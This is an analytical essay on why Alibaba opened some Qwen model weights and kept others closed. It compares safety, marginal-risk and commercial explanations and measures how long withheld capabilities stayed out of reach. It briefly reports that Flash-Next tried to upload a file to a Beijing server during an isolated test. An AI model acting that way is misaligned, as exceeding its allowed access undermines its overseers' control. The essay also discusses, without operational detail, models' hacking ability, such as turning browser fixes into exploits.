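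The 3B restriction was part of a pattern. *Alibaba's Answer to DeepSeek* describes the same arrangement for Qwen2.5-VL, a family of text and image models that Alibaba published in January 2025. The 3B model was for non-commercial use only, the 7B model came under Apache 2.0, and the 72B model had its own terms. In the first Qwen generation, too, only the smallest model had a research licence.

Alibaba removed its licence restrictions in April 2025, when it published all eight Qwen3 models, including the 235B one, under Apache 2.0. Qwen called these models "our most advanced and intelligent systems to date".

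All this rules out the idea that Alibaba chose its licences according to how dangerous each model was. Alibaba might still have had a safety limit somewhere above Qwen2.5-72B and enforced it by not publishing the weights. That would make more sense than relying on a licence, which does nothing to stop someone willing to break the law. The licences only show how Alibaba distinguished between models it had already decided to publish, and those differences seem to have depended on who the likely customers were.

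### The promise to publish Qwen2.5-Max

Alibaba announced plans to open Max models long before it opened one. On 24 February 2025, it released a preview of QwQ-Max, a reasoning model based on Qwen2.5-Max, which had been on sale for less than four weeks. In the accompanying blog post, Qwen said that an open-source launch of both models under Apache 2.0 was "planned soon".

QwQ-Max-Preview wrote the post, and Alibaba left the model's reasoning in the published text. There the model refers to the open-source release of QwQ-Max as something its user, presumably a member of the Qwen team, had asked it to mention. The reasoning is less clear on whether the user also mentioned publishing Qwen2.5-Max, so the model might have added that part itself.

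Still, Alibaba published the post under its own name, and journalists treated both promises as company policy. TestingCatalog's *Alibaba unveils QwQ-Max-Preview with advanced reasoning* (2025) reported that Alibaba had confirmed plans to open both models. The Standard's *Alibaba releases early edition of newest AI model* attributed the same plans to the development team.

Alibaba kept part of its promise. The post had also promised smaller reasoning models that people could run on their own devices, such as QwQ-32B, and Alibaba published that model under Apache 2.0 on 5 March. Willison noted in *QwQ-32B* that other developers soon offered compressed copies of 17.2 to 34.8 gigabytes, small enough for a powerful personal computer.

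Alibaba never released the weights of QwQ-Max and Qwen2.5-Max. In September 2025 it launched Qwen3-Max, which was available only through an API and the company's chat site, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Max*. *Alibaba expands Qwen3 family with 1 trillion-parameter Max* noted that its weights were unavailable, like those of the other Max models. The first Max model Alibaba published was Qwen3.8-Max, in August 2026, about 18 months after the promise.

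The promise is useful evidence because it concerns a particular Max model. Alibaba would hardly have announced that it was about to give Qwen2.5-Max away for any use if it considered the model too dangerous to publish. It may have found a problem in later tests, but only two months after the announcement it published the Qwen3 models, which it called its most advanced to date. If that description was accurate, keeping Qwen2.5-Max closed after April 2025 did not keep any higher level of general ability from the public.

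It seems more likely that the plan became outdated. DeepSeek published its open reasoning model R1 in January 2025, which gave Alibaba a reason to promise something comparable quickly. Once Qwen3 was out, few people would have wanted the older Max model, so Alibaba may have seen no point in preparing it for release. It may also have decided that it could earn more by keeping the Max name for paying customers, and the dates fit both explanations.

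Every Max model in the table was still closed in June 2026, so the record also does not show Alibaba keeping one behind an API just long enough to monitor its use. Qwen2.5-Max had been available through the API for more than a year by then, which should have been long enough if monitoring was the purpose.

### More closed models in 2026

Alibaba has always kept some models besides Max closed. When it launched Qwen2.5 in September 2024, it also offered Qwen-Plus and Qwen-Turbo, but only through its API. At that time, however, the open family included models up to 72B, the largest of which Alibaba called its open-source flagship.

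In February 2026 Alibaba went further and released the weights of a model that it also sold as Plus. Alibaba (2026) said Qwen3.5-397B-A17B was "also named" Qwen3.5-Plus and reported that it matched the much larger Qwen3-Max. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.5*, counted two models, one open and one proprietary. But *Alibaba's latest flagship models are open-weights MoE performers* describes Qwen3.5-Plus as a hosted version of the 397B model, which fits Alibaba's own wording. Customers who paid for Plus got extra services around a model whose weights anyone could download.

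That changed within two months, when Alibaba launched Qwen3.6-Plus on 2 April as a hosted model without publishing its weights. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Unveils Qwen3.6-Plus to Accelerate Agentic AI Deployment for Enterprises* (2026) promised to open only selected Qwen3.6 models "in developer-friendly sizes". Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-Plus*, a longer technical post, promised "smaller-scale variants" within days.

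Alibaba published Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 16 April 2026, and Alibaba Cloud also sold it through the API as Qwen3.6-Flash, the cheap tier. Qwen added the 27B model on 22 April. Between those dates, Alibaba released a preview of Qwen3.6-Max. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-Max-Preview* introduced it as "our next proprietary model", and CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.6-Max preview with stronger instruction-following capabilities* (2026) reported that the company billed it as the most powerful Qwen model.

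Between February and April, Alibaba moved the boundary between its open and closed models down a tier. In February a developer could download the model that Alibaba sold as Plus, but in April only the one it sold as Flash and a 27B model of similar size. The size of the largest open model in the current generation fell by about 90%, from 397 billion parameters to 35 billion.

Alibaba continued the trend with two closed models in the next generation, launching Qwen3.7-Max on 20 May and Qwen3.7-Plus in June. CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.7-Max agent model to tackle complex AI workflows* (2026) reported Alibaba's statement that Qwen3.7-Max ranked first among Chinese models in various tests.

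*Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* sees this as a shift from reaching as many people as possible to earning revenue from the best models. It notes that Alibaba had also begun charging for Qwen Code, its programming tool. In early April, Alibaba Cloud still offered every Qwen Code user 1,000 free calls a day. The article is right that the closed tier grew in 2026, but it wrongly dates the closing of the top Qwen models to late 2025. Qwen2.5-Max was already closed in January 2025.

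Here too, safety could explain why Alibaba opened Qwen3.5-397B-A17B but kept Qwen3.6-Plus closed. Alibaba promoted Qwen3.6-Plus mainly for agentic coding, in which a model plans, writes and tests software over many steps. Similar skills can help an attacker find and exploit software flaws. Alibaba would have made the same release decisions if it had set a limit on hacking ability that fell between the two models.

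But Alibaba also promoted its open models for agentic coding. It presented Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as a large improvement on the previous model of that size. The new model scored 51.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, up from 40.5. A company worried about this skill might still have considered the smaller model weak enough to release. But when Alibaba explained which models it would open, it cited sizes that suited developers and did not mention a limit on their capabilities.

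Small models suit developers better. The files for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B take up 807 gigabytes, according to Willison, so few people can run it on their own machines. But small models are also easier for an amateur attacker to run. Releasing them openly while keeping the large ones closed limits how capable the newest open models are, but does little to limit who can use them.

A fixed safety limit also doesn't easily explain the release of Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba published the weights of this much larger model on 12 August 2026, a little over four months after withholding those of Qwen3.6-Plus in April. If Qwen3.6-Plus was too capable to publish, Qwen3.8-Max should have been too, unless Alibaba had raised the limit in the meantime.

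## Two models of equal size, one opened and one kept closed

Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026 but withheld those of its successor, Qwen4-Max, in November. Both models have 2.4 trillion parameters, and they launched within about three months of each other. These similarities make the two decisions close to a natural experiment, so the difference between them should be easier to explain.

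| | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen4-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Preview | Mid-July 2026 | 11 November 2026 |
| General launch | 3 August 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Weights | Published 12 August 2026 | Not published by 5 December 2026 |
| Main parameters | 2.4 trillion | 2.4 trillion |
| Active parameters | 95 billion | 71 billion |
| Architecture | Qwen3.5 | Qwen4 |
| Price per million tokens outside China | $2.00 input, $6.00 output | $1.50 input, $4.50 output |
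| DeepSWE 1.1 (software engineering) | 56.6 | 75.7 |

Both DeepSWE scores are Alibaba's own, and it may not have tested the two models in quite the same way.

Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max are equal in size only if Qwen4-Max's "N-gram" parameters are left out. Deutscher (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations*, describes a "backbone" of 2.4 trillion parameters that does the main processing, plus 328 billion N-gram parameters. An n-gram is a short run of consecutive tokens, and the model can look up stored results for common runs instead of computing them each time. With these parameters included, Qwen4-Max is about 14% larger than Qwen3.8-Max, but it uses a quarter fewer active parameters per token.

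### How Alibaba came to open Qwen3.8-Max

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. According to Fortune (2026), it attracted more attention worldwide than any model since DeepSeek's R1. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max at a conference in Shanghai within days of the launch. Customers could try the preview through three of Alibaba's services at a tenth of the standard price, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks*. Alibaba ranked the model just behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 but published no scores to support the ranking.

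Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July. On 3 August, Alibaba opened its paid service to developers worldwide and promised to release the weights of Qwen3.8-Max the following week, as Zhang reported in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers* (2026). Alibaba published them on 12 August, 16 days after Moonshot published K3's.

Alibaba could hardly have built Qwen3.8-Max in response to K3, because training a model of that size takes much longer than a few weeks. But it could have quickly changed its mind about publishing the weights. It had launched the previous Max model, Qwen3.7-Max, in May and kept it closed. While Alibaba kept its best models closed, Moonshot and Z.AI alternated at the top of the open-weight rankings. The dates suggest that K3 influenced the decision, though Alibaba may have planned the release before K3 appeared.

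If K3 did prompt the release, Alibaba's motive could have been commercial or a judgement about marginal risk. K3 scored slightly higher than Qwen3.8-Max on one independent index of general ability (60 to 58), so Alibaba could have argued that it was giving attackers little they did not already have. This argument is weaker for hacking, where The Decoder reports that K3 fell well short of the best Western models in independent tests. To apply the marginal-risk test carefully, Alibaba would have needed to compare the two models' hacking abilities as well as their general scores.

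Alibaba also had little time to learn from how customers used the model. It published the weights nine days after the general launch and less than four weeks after the preview. That is at the very short end of Solaiman's estimate of how long substantial research into misuse would take. Alibaba may have done most of its testing before the preview, but judging by these dates, it doesn't seem to have been using paid access to watch for misuse.

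### What the open version left out

The downloadable Qwen3.8-Max lacks the paid version's image input and non-reasoning mode. According to Qwen's model card, it handles 262,144 tokens by default, and users can extend this to about a million. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* is therefore only partly right when it adds that the downloadable version does not support the full million-token context.

Alibaba advertised Qwen3.8-Max's skill at programming and at long unsupervised tasks on the model's download page. These skills are the closest to hacking, so we would expect Alibaba to have weakened them if it had been holding back dangerous abilities. According to the model card, Qwen3.8-Max scored 86.6 on Terminal Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, against 74.5 for the closed Qwen3.7-Max, and it did better on all 31 tests in the card. Alibaba therefore gave away a more capable model in August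 than the one it had withheld in May.

Image input doesn't seem to have worried Alibaba either, since two weeks later it published Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which accepts images. Alibaba more likely left these features out of the open Max model to give customers something to pay for, although it may also have found a text-only version easier to prepare.

The licence fits the commercial reading as well. It has the $50 million clause for businesses that resell the model or build AI work assistants on it, and it also requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to credit the model. The news site Forkast reads the terms as an attempt to control anyone who builds a competing service on Alibaba's technology. Elsewhere, Forkast says Alibaba and Moonshot both favour licences that share revenue with the developer, and contrasts them with DeepSeek, which charges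 no royalties. If that is right, Alibaba followed Moonshot's example in its terms as well as in publishing the weights.

### The smaller models and the September update

Alibaba published two smaller models from the same generation in August. It released Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0 with all its features. According to eWeek, Alibaba says the model can run on consumer hardware and, in compressed form, on a laptop.

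Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on 26 August as an open-weight preview of the design it planned to use for Qwen4. Constantin (2026), in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*, gives its size as 125 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* notes that this figure excludes an n-gram table of 51 billion parameters, which brings the total to 176 billion.

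Flash-Next is a small fraction of the size of Qwen3.8-Max, but its licence is stricter for businesses that sell access to it. A user posted the licence on Qwen's download page, in a thread asking why it wasn't Apache 2.0. It requires any business that offers models as a service, whatever the business's revenue, to get separate permission before using Flash-Next commercially. A start-up earning $1 million a year could therefore sell access to the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max without asking Alibaba, but would need permission to sell access to Flash-Next.

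Competition explains these terms better than danger does, since terms based on danger should have been stricter for the more capable model. Few companies have the machines to run Qwen3.8-Max, but many could run a model with only 6 billion active parameters and undercut Alibaba's price. The licence's definition of the AI work assistants that need permission gives two Alibaba products, Qoder and QwenWork, as examples. Constantin doubts that such a licence qualifies for the European Union AI Act's exemption for open-source models.

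Alibaba then updated its flagship without publishing new weights. The new version's name, Qwen3.8-Max-0902, indicates a date of 2 September, three weeks after the original weights came out. TechNode reports that Alibaba trained it further for programming and office work, and offered it through its own services and API. DataNorth's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-Max-0902 for coding, agents and vision* describes it as a new hosted version and "not another weights release".

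Alibaba therefore began keeping its best model closed again before Qwen4. People who had downloaded Qwen3.8-Max had the text abilities of Alibaba's best model for about three weeks, after which paying customers had a better version.

This was a smaller step than withholding a new generation. A company might not bother to prepare terabytes of files for a minor improvement. But Alibaba had no general rule against publishing updates, since it had released the weights of improved Qwen3 models in July and August 2025.

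Safety is probably not why Alibaba kept the update closed. Alibaba said the model's score for front-end programming on CodeArena, a ranking based on people's votes, rose by 22 points to 1,691. By the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer the new version to the old one in about 53% of direct comparisons. If safety were the reason, that small improvement would have to be enough to make the model unsafe to release. The update may have improved other skills more, including some useful for hacking, but DataNorth notes that Alibaba published no new table of scores with it.

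### How Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max

Alibaba began a limited preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November and made the model generally available through its API and apps on 16 November. *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for AI developers, reports that the launch announcement did not mention releasing the Max weights. Alibaba promised only that smaller Qwen4 models would be open.

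Alibaba could still publish the weights of Qwen4-Max, since omitting them from the announcement does not rule out a later release. But it promised the weights of Qwen3.8-Max on the day of that model's general launch and delivered them nine days later. By 5 December, 19 days after Qwen4-Max launched, Alibaba had not published its weights.

Alibaba has begun to keep its promise about the smaller models. On 4 December it released Qwen4-35B-A3B under Apache 2.0, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). The model accepts images and video, handles more than a million tokens as supplied, and lets users turn reasoning off. Alibaba had reserved these features for paying customers of Qwen3.8-Max, so it evidently doesn't consider them too dangerous to publish in a small model.

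The open model has 35 billion parameters, about 1.5% as many as Qwen4-Max's backbone, but it improves on Alibaba's earlier small models. *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that the model beat Qwen3.8-27B on ten of the published tests and the much larger Flash-Next on six, and that it can run in 18 gigabytes of memory.

### What had changed by November

Neither size nor the Max name can explain why Alibaba opened one model and not the other. A parameter limit would have had to fall between 2.4 and about 2.7 trillion, and it would separate the two models only if Alibaba counted the n-gram table. The closed model has fewer active parameters than the open one. A rule that Max models stay closed would have kept Qwen3.8-Max closed too.

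The two Max models do differ in capability. Alibaba's reported score on DeepSWE 1.1 rose from 56.6 to 75.7, which Stan places just above the 74.2 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The two release decisions are therefore consistent with a safety limit somewhere between the two models.

But that limit would not explain why Alibaba has never published the weaker Qwen3.7-Max. Alibaba would need to have had another reason, or to have raised its limit over the summer and enforced the new one in November. Alibaba also removed training data on attack skills, which should have made Qwen4-Max's weights somewhat safer to publish.

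Marginal risk could explain a moving limit, but it is hard to judge from Qwen4-Max's launch how the model compares with its rivals. According to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), Alibaba reported that Qwen4-Max beat both Claude Fable 5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on programming tests. According to the Korean forum post, Qwen4-Max came first on only four of the 16 tests in Alibaba's announcement, and Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.1 led on the other 12. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 and Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2.

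These results make it hard to argue that Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max because it was far ahead of every other model. Releasing its weights could still have added risk, though. Nobody can download Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, so a model that trails them could be a large improvement for an attacker who relies on open weights.

The architecture was also new, and a company might keep weights closed to stop competitors from copying its design. Alibaba had redesigned three parts of the model. The attention mechanism, which relates each token to others in the text, now skips unneeded material. The connections that carry information past some layers have adjustable gates. The third change is the n-gram table.

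Protecting the design is a weak explanation, however, because Alibaba had already published most of it. Flash-Next, which has a similar attention method, gated connections and an n-gram table, came out nearly three months before Qwen4-Max. Alibaba then published Qwen4-35B-A3B. Competitors could study the new architecture in either model, but they could not get the results of training it at the largest scale, and those may be what Alibaba wanted to keep.

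The new design did make Qwen4-Max more attractive to sell. On Work360, Alibaba's own test of office tasks, the average cost of a task fell 62%, from $4.43 to $1.67. TechNode reported a fall of 58% in Chinese prices. The savings came partly from lower prices and partly from using fewer tokens. Alibaba therefore had more to lose if it released the model openly without a licence that stopped other cloud companies from offering it.

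Outside pressure on Alibaba had also grown by November. In October the Canadian AI company Cohere said that Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. Stan links Alibaba's safety changes in Qwen4-Max to the scrutiny of earlier models. A Chinese export proposal, also from October, could have given the company another reason for caution.

Neither event can explain why Alibaba kept the September update closed, since both came later. They could have affected the decision on Qwen4-Max, but they did not stop Alibaba from publishing Qwen4-35B-A3B in December. The company therefore did not retreat from open weights in general. A rule or warning that applied only to the most capable models would fit both decisions.

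### Why the pair cannot isolate a cause

The model's capability, design and running cost all changed between August and November, as did the competition and the outside pressure. Any of these could account for the different decisions, alone or in combination, and two cases are too few to separate them.

General arguments for openness don't explain the difference either, because most apply equally to both models. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst whom Zhang interviewed for the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, argued that open models create ecosystems, which give a company longer-lasting advantages than selling a closed model as a product through an API. That may explain why Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max, but not why it kept Qwen4-Max closed, unless the ecosystem had become less valuable by November.

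Opening Qwen3.8-Max in August might well have led Alibaba to keep its next Max model closed in November, even if the two were equally dangerous. The first release had already shown that Alibaba could compete with Moonshot at the top of the open-weight rankings, so opening another Max model three months later might have added less to its reputation. Suppose, using invented figures, that the benefits of publishing were worth 10 in August and 6 in November, while the drawbacks stayed at 8. Alibaba would then have opened the first model and withheld the second. It may also have learned from the August release how many customers it lost by publishing the weights.

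The September update is easier to compare with the original Qwen3.8-Max, since both belong to the same generation and came out before the October events. Alibaba released the original's weights in August and, within three weeks, kept the update's closed. This change came without a new architecture and, judging by the one reported score, without a large gain in capability. That favours a commercial explanation, in which Alibaba used open weights to win attention and then kept improvements for paying customers.

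Even that comparison has a weakness, because an update to an existing model attracts less attention than a new model. Alibaba may have seen little benefit in publishing the update, without having decided anything about future Max models. It also faced a new choice in November, and its reasons for keeping Qwen4-Max closed may differ from its reasons for keeping a modest update closed.

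## How long a withheld capability stays withheld

Alibaba launched Qwen3.7-Max in May 2026 and has never published its weights. Since August, however, anyone has been able to download Qwen models that score higher on general tests, so Alibaba withheld that level of general ability from download for only about three months.

Release lag measures how long the ability stays out of reach. For a closed Max model that scored S on some test:

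release lag = date of the first open-weight Qwen model to score at least S − launch date of the closed Max model

A negative lag means that an open Qwen model had already reached the Max model's level when the Max model launched. If no open model has reached that level yet, we know only the lag's minimum length.

### How quickly open Qwen models caught up

| Closed model | Open model that matched it | Test | Closed score | Open score | Lag |
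|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max, 29 January 2025 | QwQ-32B, 5 March 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | 60.1 | 65.6 | 35 days |
| Qwen2.5-Max, 29 January 2025 | Qwen3-235B-A22B with reasoning off, 28 April 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | 60.1 | 62.9 | 89 days |
| Qwen3-Max, 24 September 2025 | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, 25 July 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 144.9 | 145.8 | −61 days |
| Qwen3.7-Max, 20 May 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max, 12 August 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 47 | 58 | 84 days |
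| Qwen4-Max, 16 November 2026 | None by 5 December 2026 | DeepSWE 1.1 | 75.7 | None as high | At least 19 days |

Tech-Now's *Qwen2.5-Max* reproduces Alibaba's launch scores for that model. They include 89.4 on Arena-Hard, in which an AI judge compares answers to difficult requests, 60.1 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 62.2 on LiveBench, a general test. Alibaba later reported higher scores of 96.1, 62.9 and 62.5 for the open Qwen3-235B-A22B with its reasoning switched off. The lag between the closed model and the open one was 89 days on all three tests.

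These comparisons are fair only if Alibaba ran the tests the same way both times. Both sets of results include DeepSeek-V3, and its scores on the three tests are the same in each. This suggests that the settings matched, though Alibaba may have copied the scores from one table to the other.

Scores on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, clearly aren't comparable between the two sets of results, since DeepSeek-V3 scored 37.6 in the first and 33.1 in the second. Qwen2.5-Max scored 38.7 in the first set, 1.1 points above DeepSeek-V3. The open model scored 35.3 in the second, 2.2 points above DeepSeek-V3, so it was probably at least as good as Qwen2.5-Max despite its lower score.

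The lag shrinks to 35 days or less if reasoning models count. QwQ-32B scored 89.5 on Arena-Hard, 65.6 on GPQA-Diamond and 72.0 on LiveBench. It is the better comparison to Qwen2.5-Max for judging misuse, because an attacker cares about the answer and not how the model arrived at it. An engineer might still call the comparison unequal, because QwQ-32B reasons at length before answering and Qwen2.5-Max did not.

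Qwen3-Max may never have been ahead of Alibaba's open models. It scores 144.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that the research organisation Epoch AI builds from the results of many tests. An open Qwen3 reasoning model from two months earlier scores 145.8, although Epoch AI roughly estimates that Alibaba used three times as much computation to train Qwen3-Max.

The 0.9-point difference is much smaller than the uncertainty. Epoch AI's range for Qwen3-Max is 139.8 to 159.4. *Qwen3 Max Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, gives Qwen3-Max 31 on the company's index. The company gave the open model 29, though possibly on a different version of the index. If Qwen3-Max was ahead, the first open model to match it was probably Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which launched 145 days after Qwen3-Max and has an Epoch AI score of 146.1.

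Alibaba gained a clear lead over its own open models in January 2026, when it launched Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning version of Qwen3-Max. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 40 points, 11 more than the open Qwen3 reasoning model. Alibaba released the open Qwen3.5-397B-A17B 21 days later. If Alibaba's claim that this model matched Qwen3-Max also holds for the reasoning version, the lag was three weeks. The lag was at most 198 days, since Qwen3.8-Max had clearly passed Qwen3-Max-Thinking's level by August.

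### Qwen3.7-Max and the change of test

Artificial Analysis changed its index between the launches of Qwen3.7-Max and Qwen3.8-Max, so their launch scores can't be compared directly. In May, *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* gave the model's score as 56.6 on an index of ten tests. By August the index had nine tests, and the same model scored 47, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Qwen3.8-Max scored 58 on the new version, which put it 11 points ahead of Qwen3.7-Max, but it would look barely better if compared with the old 56.6.

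The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8* gives slightly lower scores, 46 for Qwen3.7-Max and 56 for Qwen3.8-Max, but the order is the same. Qwen3.8-Max is also ahead on all 31 published tests in Alibaba's own results. On any of these measures, the lag was at most 84 days.

A much smaller open model had also passed Qwen3.7-Max by 17 August. Willison (2026) reported that day that Qwen3.8-27B scored 52, one point behind GLM-5.2, an open Z.AI model with 753 billion parameters. Within 89 days of launching Qwen3.7-Max as a paid service, Alibaba had therefore given away a model that had a higher general score and could run on a laptop in compressed form. Running it would cost an attacker much less than running the weights of a typical Max model.

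### Max models that open Qwen models haven't matched

In Epoch AI's May 2026 comparison, the closed Qwen3.6-Max-Preview scored 150.2, ahead of the best open Qwen model at 146.1. But Qwen3.7-Max had just overtaken every other Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Digital Applied (2026), and Qwen3.8-Max then overtook it. The open models' lag behind Qwen3.6-Max-Preview was therefore probably no more than 114 days.

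No open Qwen model has yet matched Qwen4-Max. Alibaba released the open model Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December, 18 days after Qwen4-Max launched, but Yicai's *千问大模型正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026) reports only that some of its abilities rival those of Qwen3.8-Flash, a model from a cheaper tier. Qwen4-Max still scores well above Qwen3.8-Max on DeepSWE 1.1. An open Qwen model could match Qwen4-Max as early as next month, or it could take years.

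Leaving out such cases would make lags look shorter than they are, because the average would include only closed models that open ones have already matched. A common way of measuring the gap between developers has this problem. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) starts from an open model and looks back to the first closed model that scored as high. By this method GLM-5.2, which scored 51 points in June 2026, was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, and the method doesn't measure how long open models would take to match it.

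### What the short lags mean

The completed lags are hard to reconcile with a permanent safety limit on general ability. If Alibaba had considered the abilities of Qwen3.7-Max too dangerous for the public in May, it presumably would not have published two models in August that were more capable. A temporary limit is still possible, as is a permanent one at a level that Alibaba's models had not reached by August.

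The lags are about as long as they would be if Alibaba had kept publishing open models on its usual schedule. Between 2023 and April 2026, the median gap between its open launches was 129 days. If every gap were that long and Max models launched at random times, the average wait for the next open launch would be about 65 days. The waits after Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3.7-Max were 35 and 84 days. The comparison is rough because the gaps varied a lot, but it gives no reason to think Alibaba added time for safety.

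This lag is commercially useful. Customers who want the best Qwen model pay for it while it is new, and by the time an open model matches it, Alibaba has a better one to sell. The company can therefore release open models as capable as its earlier flagships without losing those customers.

### Whether a delay can be a precaution

Someone who thinks Alibaba is being careful could reply that even a short delay makes people safer if they use it to improve their defences. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that defenders with access to the best closed models can use the gap between open and closed models to prepare, before similar hacking abilities become available without the same safeguards. On this view, a company could sincerely consider a model too dangerous to publish in May and safe enough by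 August.

Z.AI, for example, said in August that it would delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, and would use the time to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that Z.AI published the model's scores on two hacking tests, CyberGym and ExploitBench. The article contrasts this temporary limit with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

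How much a delay helps depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose they finish protecting their systems at a steady rate of r per year, so a share 1 − e^(−rt) have finished after t years. If each takes a month on average (r = 12), about 94% would finish within the 84 days between Qwen3.7-Max and Qwen3.8-Max, and 37% within Z.AI's two weeks. If each takes two years on average (r = 0.5), the shares fall to 11% and 2%. The same delay can therefore help substantially with flaws that a software company can fix quickly but be nearly useless for a hospital with old equipment.

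Observers disagree about which case is more typical. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Clem Delangue, head of Hugging Face, who argues that a system able to stop one attack can stop millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Papadatos, a critic of open-sourcing dangerous capabilities, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

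A finding from October 2026 supports Papadatos. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. The fixes were already public, so the model could use them to find the flaws in the old version. It produced working attacks for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Z.AI's two-week delay could help Firefox's developers fix flaws they already knew about, but it couldn't stop anyone from using the published model against the next fix.

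If Alibaba was delaying releases as a precaution, it should have set a date or a condition for ending each delay, as Z.AI did. It should also have given security teams access to the model before ordinary customers, and been able to point to flaws those teams fixed during the delay. But anyone with an account could use Qwen3.7-Max free through Alibaba's chat service, so attackers had access at the same time as defenders, although Alibaba could have monitored what the attackers did.

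Alibaba doesn't seem to have held back programming and computer use, the skills closest to hacking, for longer than other skills. We would expect a longer delay for dangerous skills than for harmless ones, but Qwen3.8-Max overtook Qwen3.7-Max on every published test on the same day, including the command-line test. Few of those tests are good measures of attack skills, so Alibaba may have treated hacking differently without it showing in the results.

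### How Qwen compares with the best models elsewhere

Alibaba's best models have usually been just behind the frontier. In early 2025, Alibaba reported that Qwen2.5-Max ranked seventh on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, and first for mathematics and coding. In April 2026, Epoch AI gave Qwen3.6-Max-Preview almost the same score as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. In August, Qwen3.8-Max ranked fifth on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Moonshot's open Kimi K3.

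Qwen4-Max seems to be in a similar position. AlternativeTo's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max, its most advanced AI model* (2026) reports that the testing company Vals AI ranked it first among Chinese models, while Artificial Analysis put it slightly behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A model near the top doesn't stay there for long. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* gives the September update of Qwen3.8-Max 34 points on the newest version of the index, where the median for comparable models is 44. The model itself is no worse, but the tests are harder and many of the models it is compared with are newer.

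Open models in general trail the best closed ones by several months, but the estimates depend on what each organisation measures:

| Source | Date | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| AISI | Most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | After June 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
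| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got similar results for GLM-5.2. It found the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

The risk added by publishing a Max model's weights depends mainly on how far the model exceeds the best open models that people can already download. Stronger closed models matter less because their developers can monitor users and ban them, which is impossible with downloaded weights. A closed model is therefore a much worse substitute than another open model for an attacker who needs many attempts and can't risk discovery.

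By that standard, Alibaba often had little to protect. In January 2026 it launched Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which scored 40 on the Artificial Analysis index. Two open models from other Chinese developers, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7, already scored 42. The next day, Moonshot published Kimi K2.5, which scored 47. In April, Moonshot published Kimi K2.6 on the same day that Alibaba previewed Qwen3.6-Max. Epoch AI gives the open Kimi model 151.6 and the closed Qwen model 150.2, a difference well within the uncertainty.

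Qwen3.7-Max was probably an exception when it came out, since no other Chinese model ranked as high and Chinese developers made most of the leading open models. But by 17 June GLM-5.2 had passed it, scoring 51 points to its 46. Publishing the weights of Qwen3.7-Max might have helped attackers in May, but four weeks later it would have added little general ability to what they could already download. Marginal risk from general ability could therefore explain why Alibaba withheld the weights at first, but not why it never published them.

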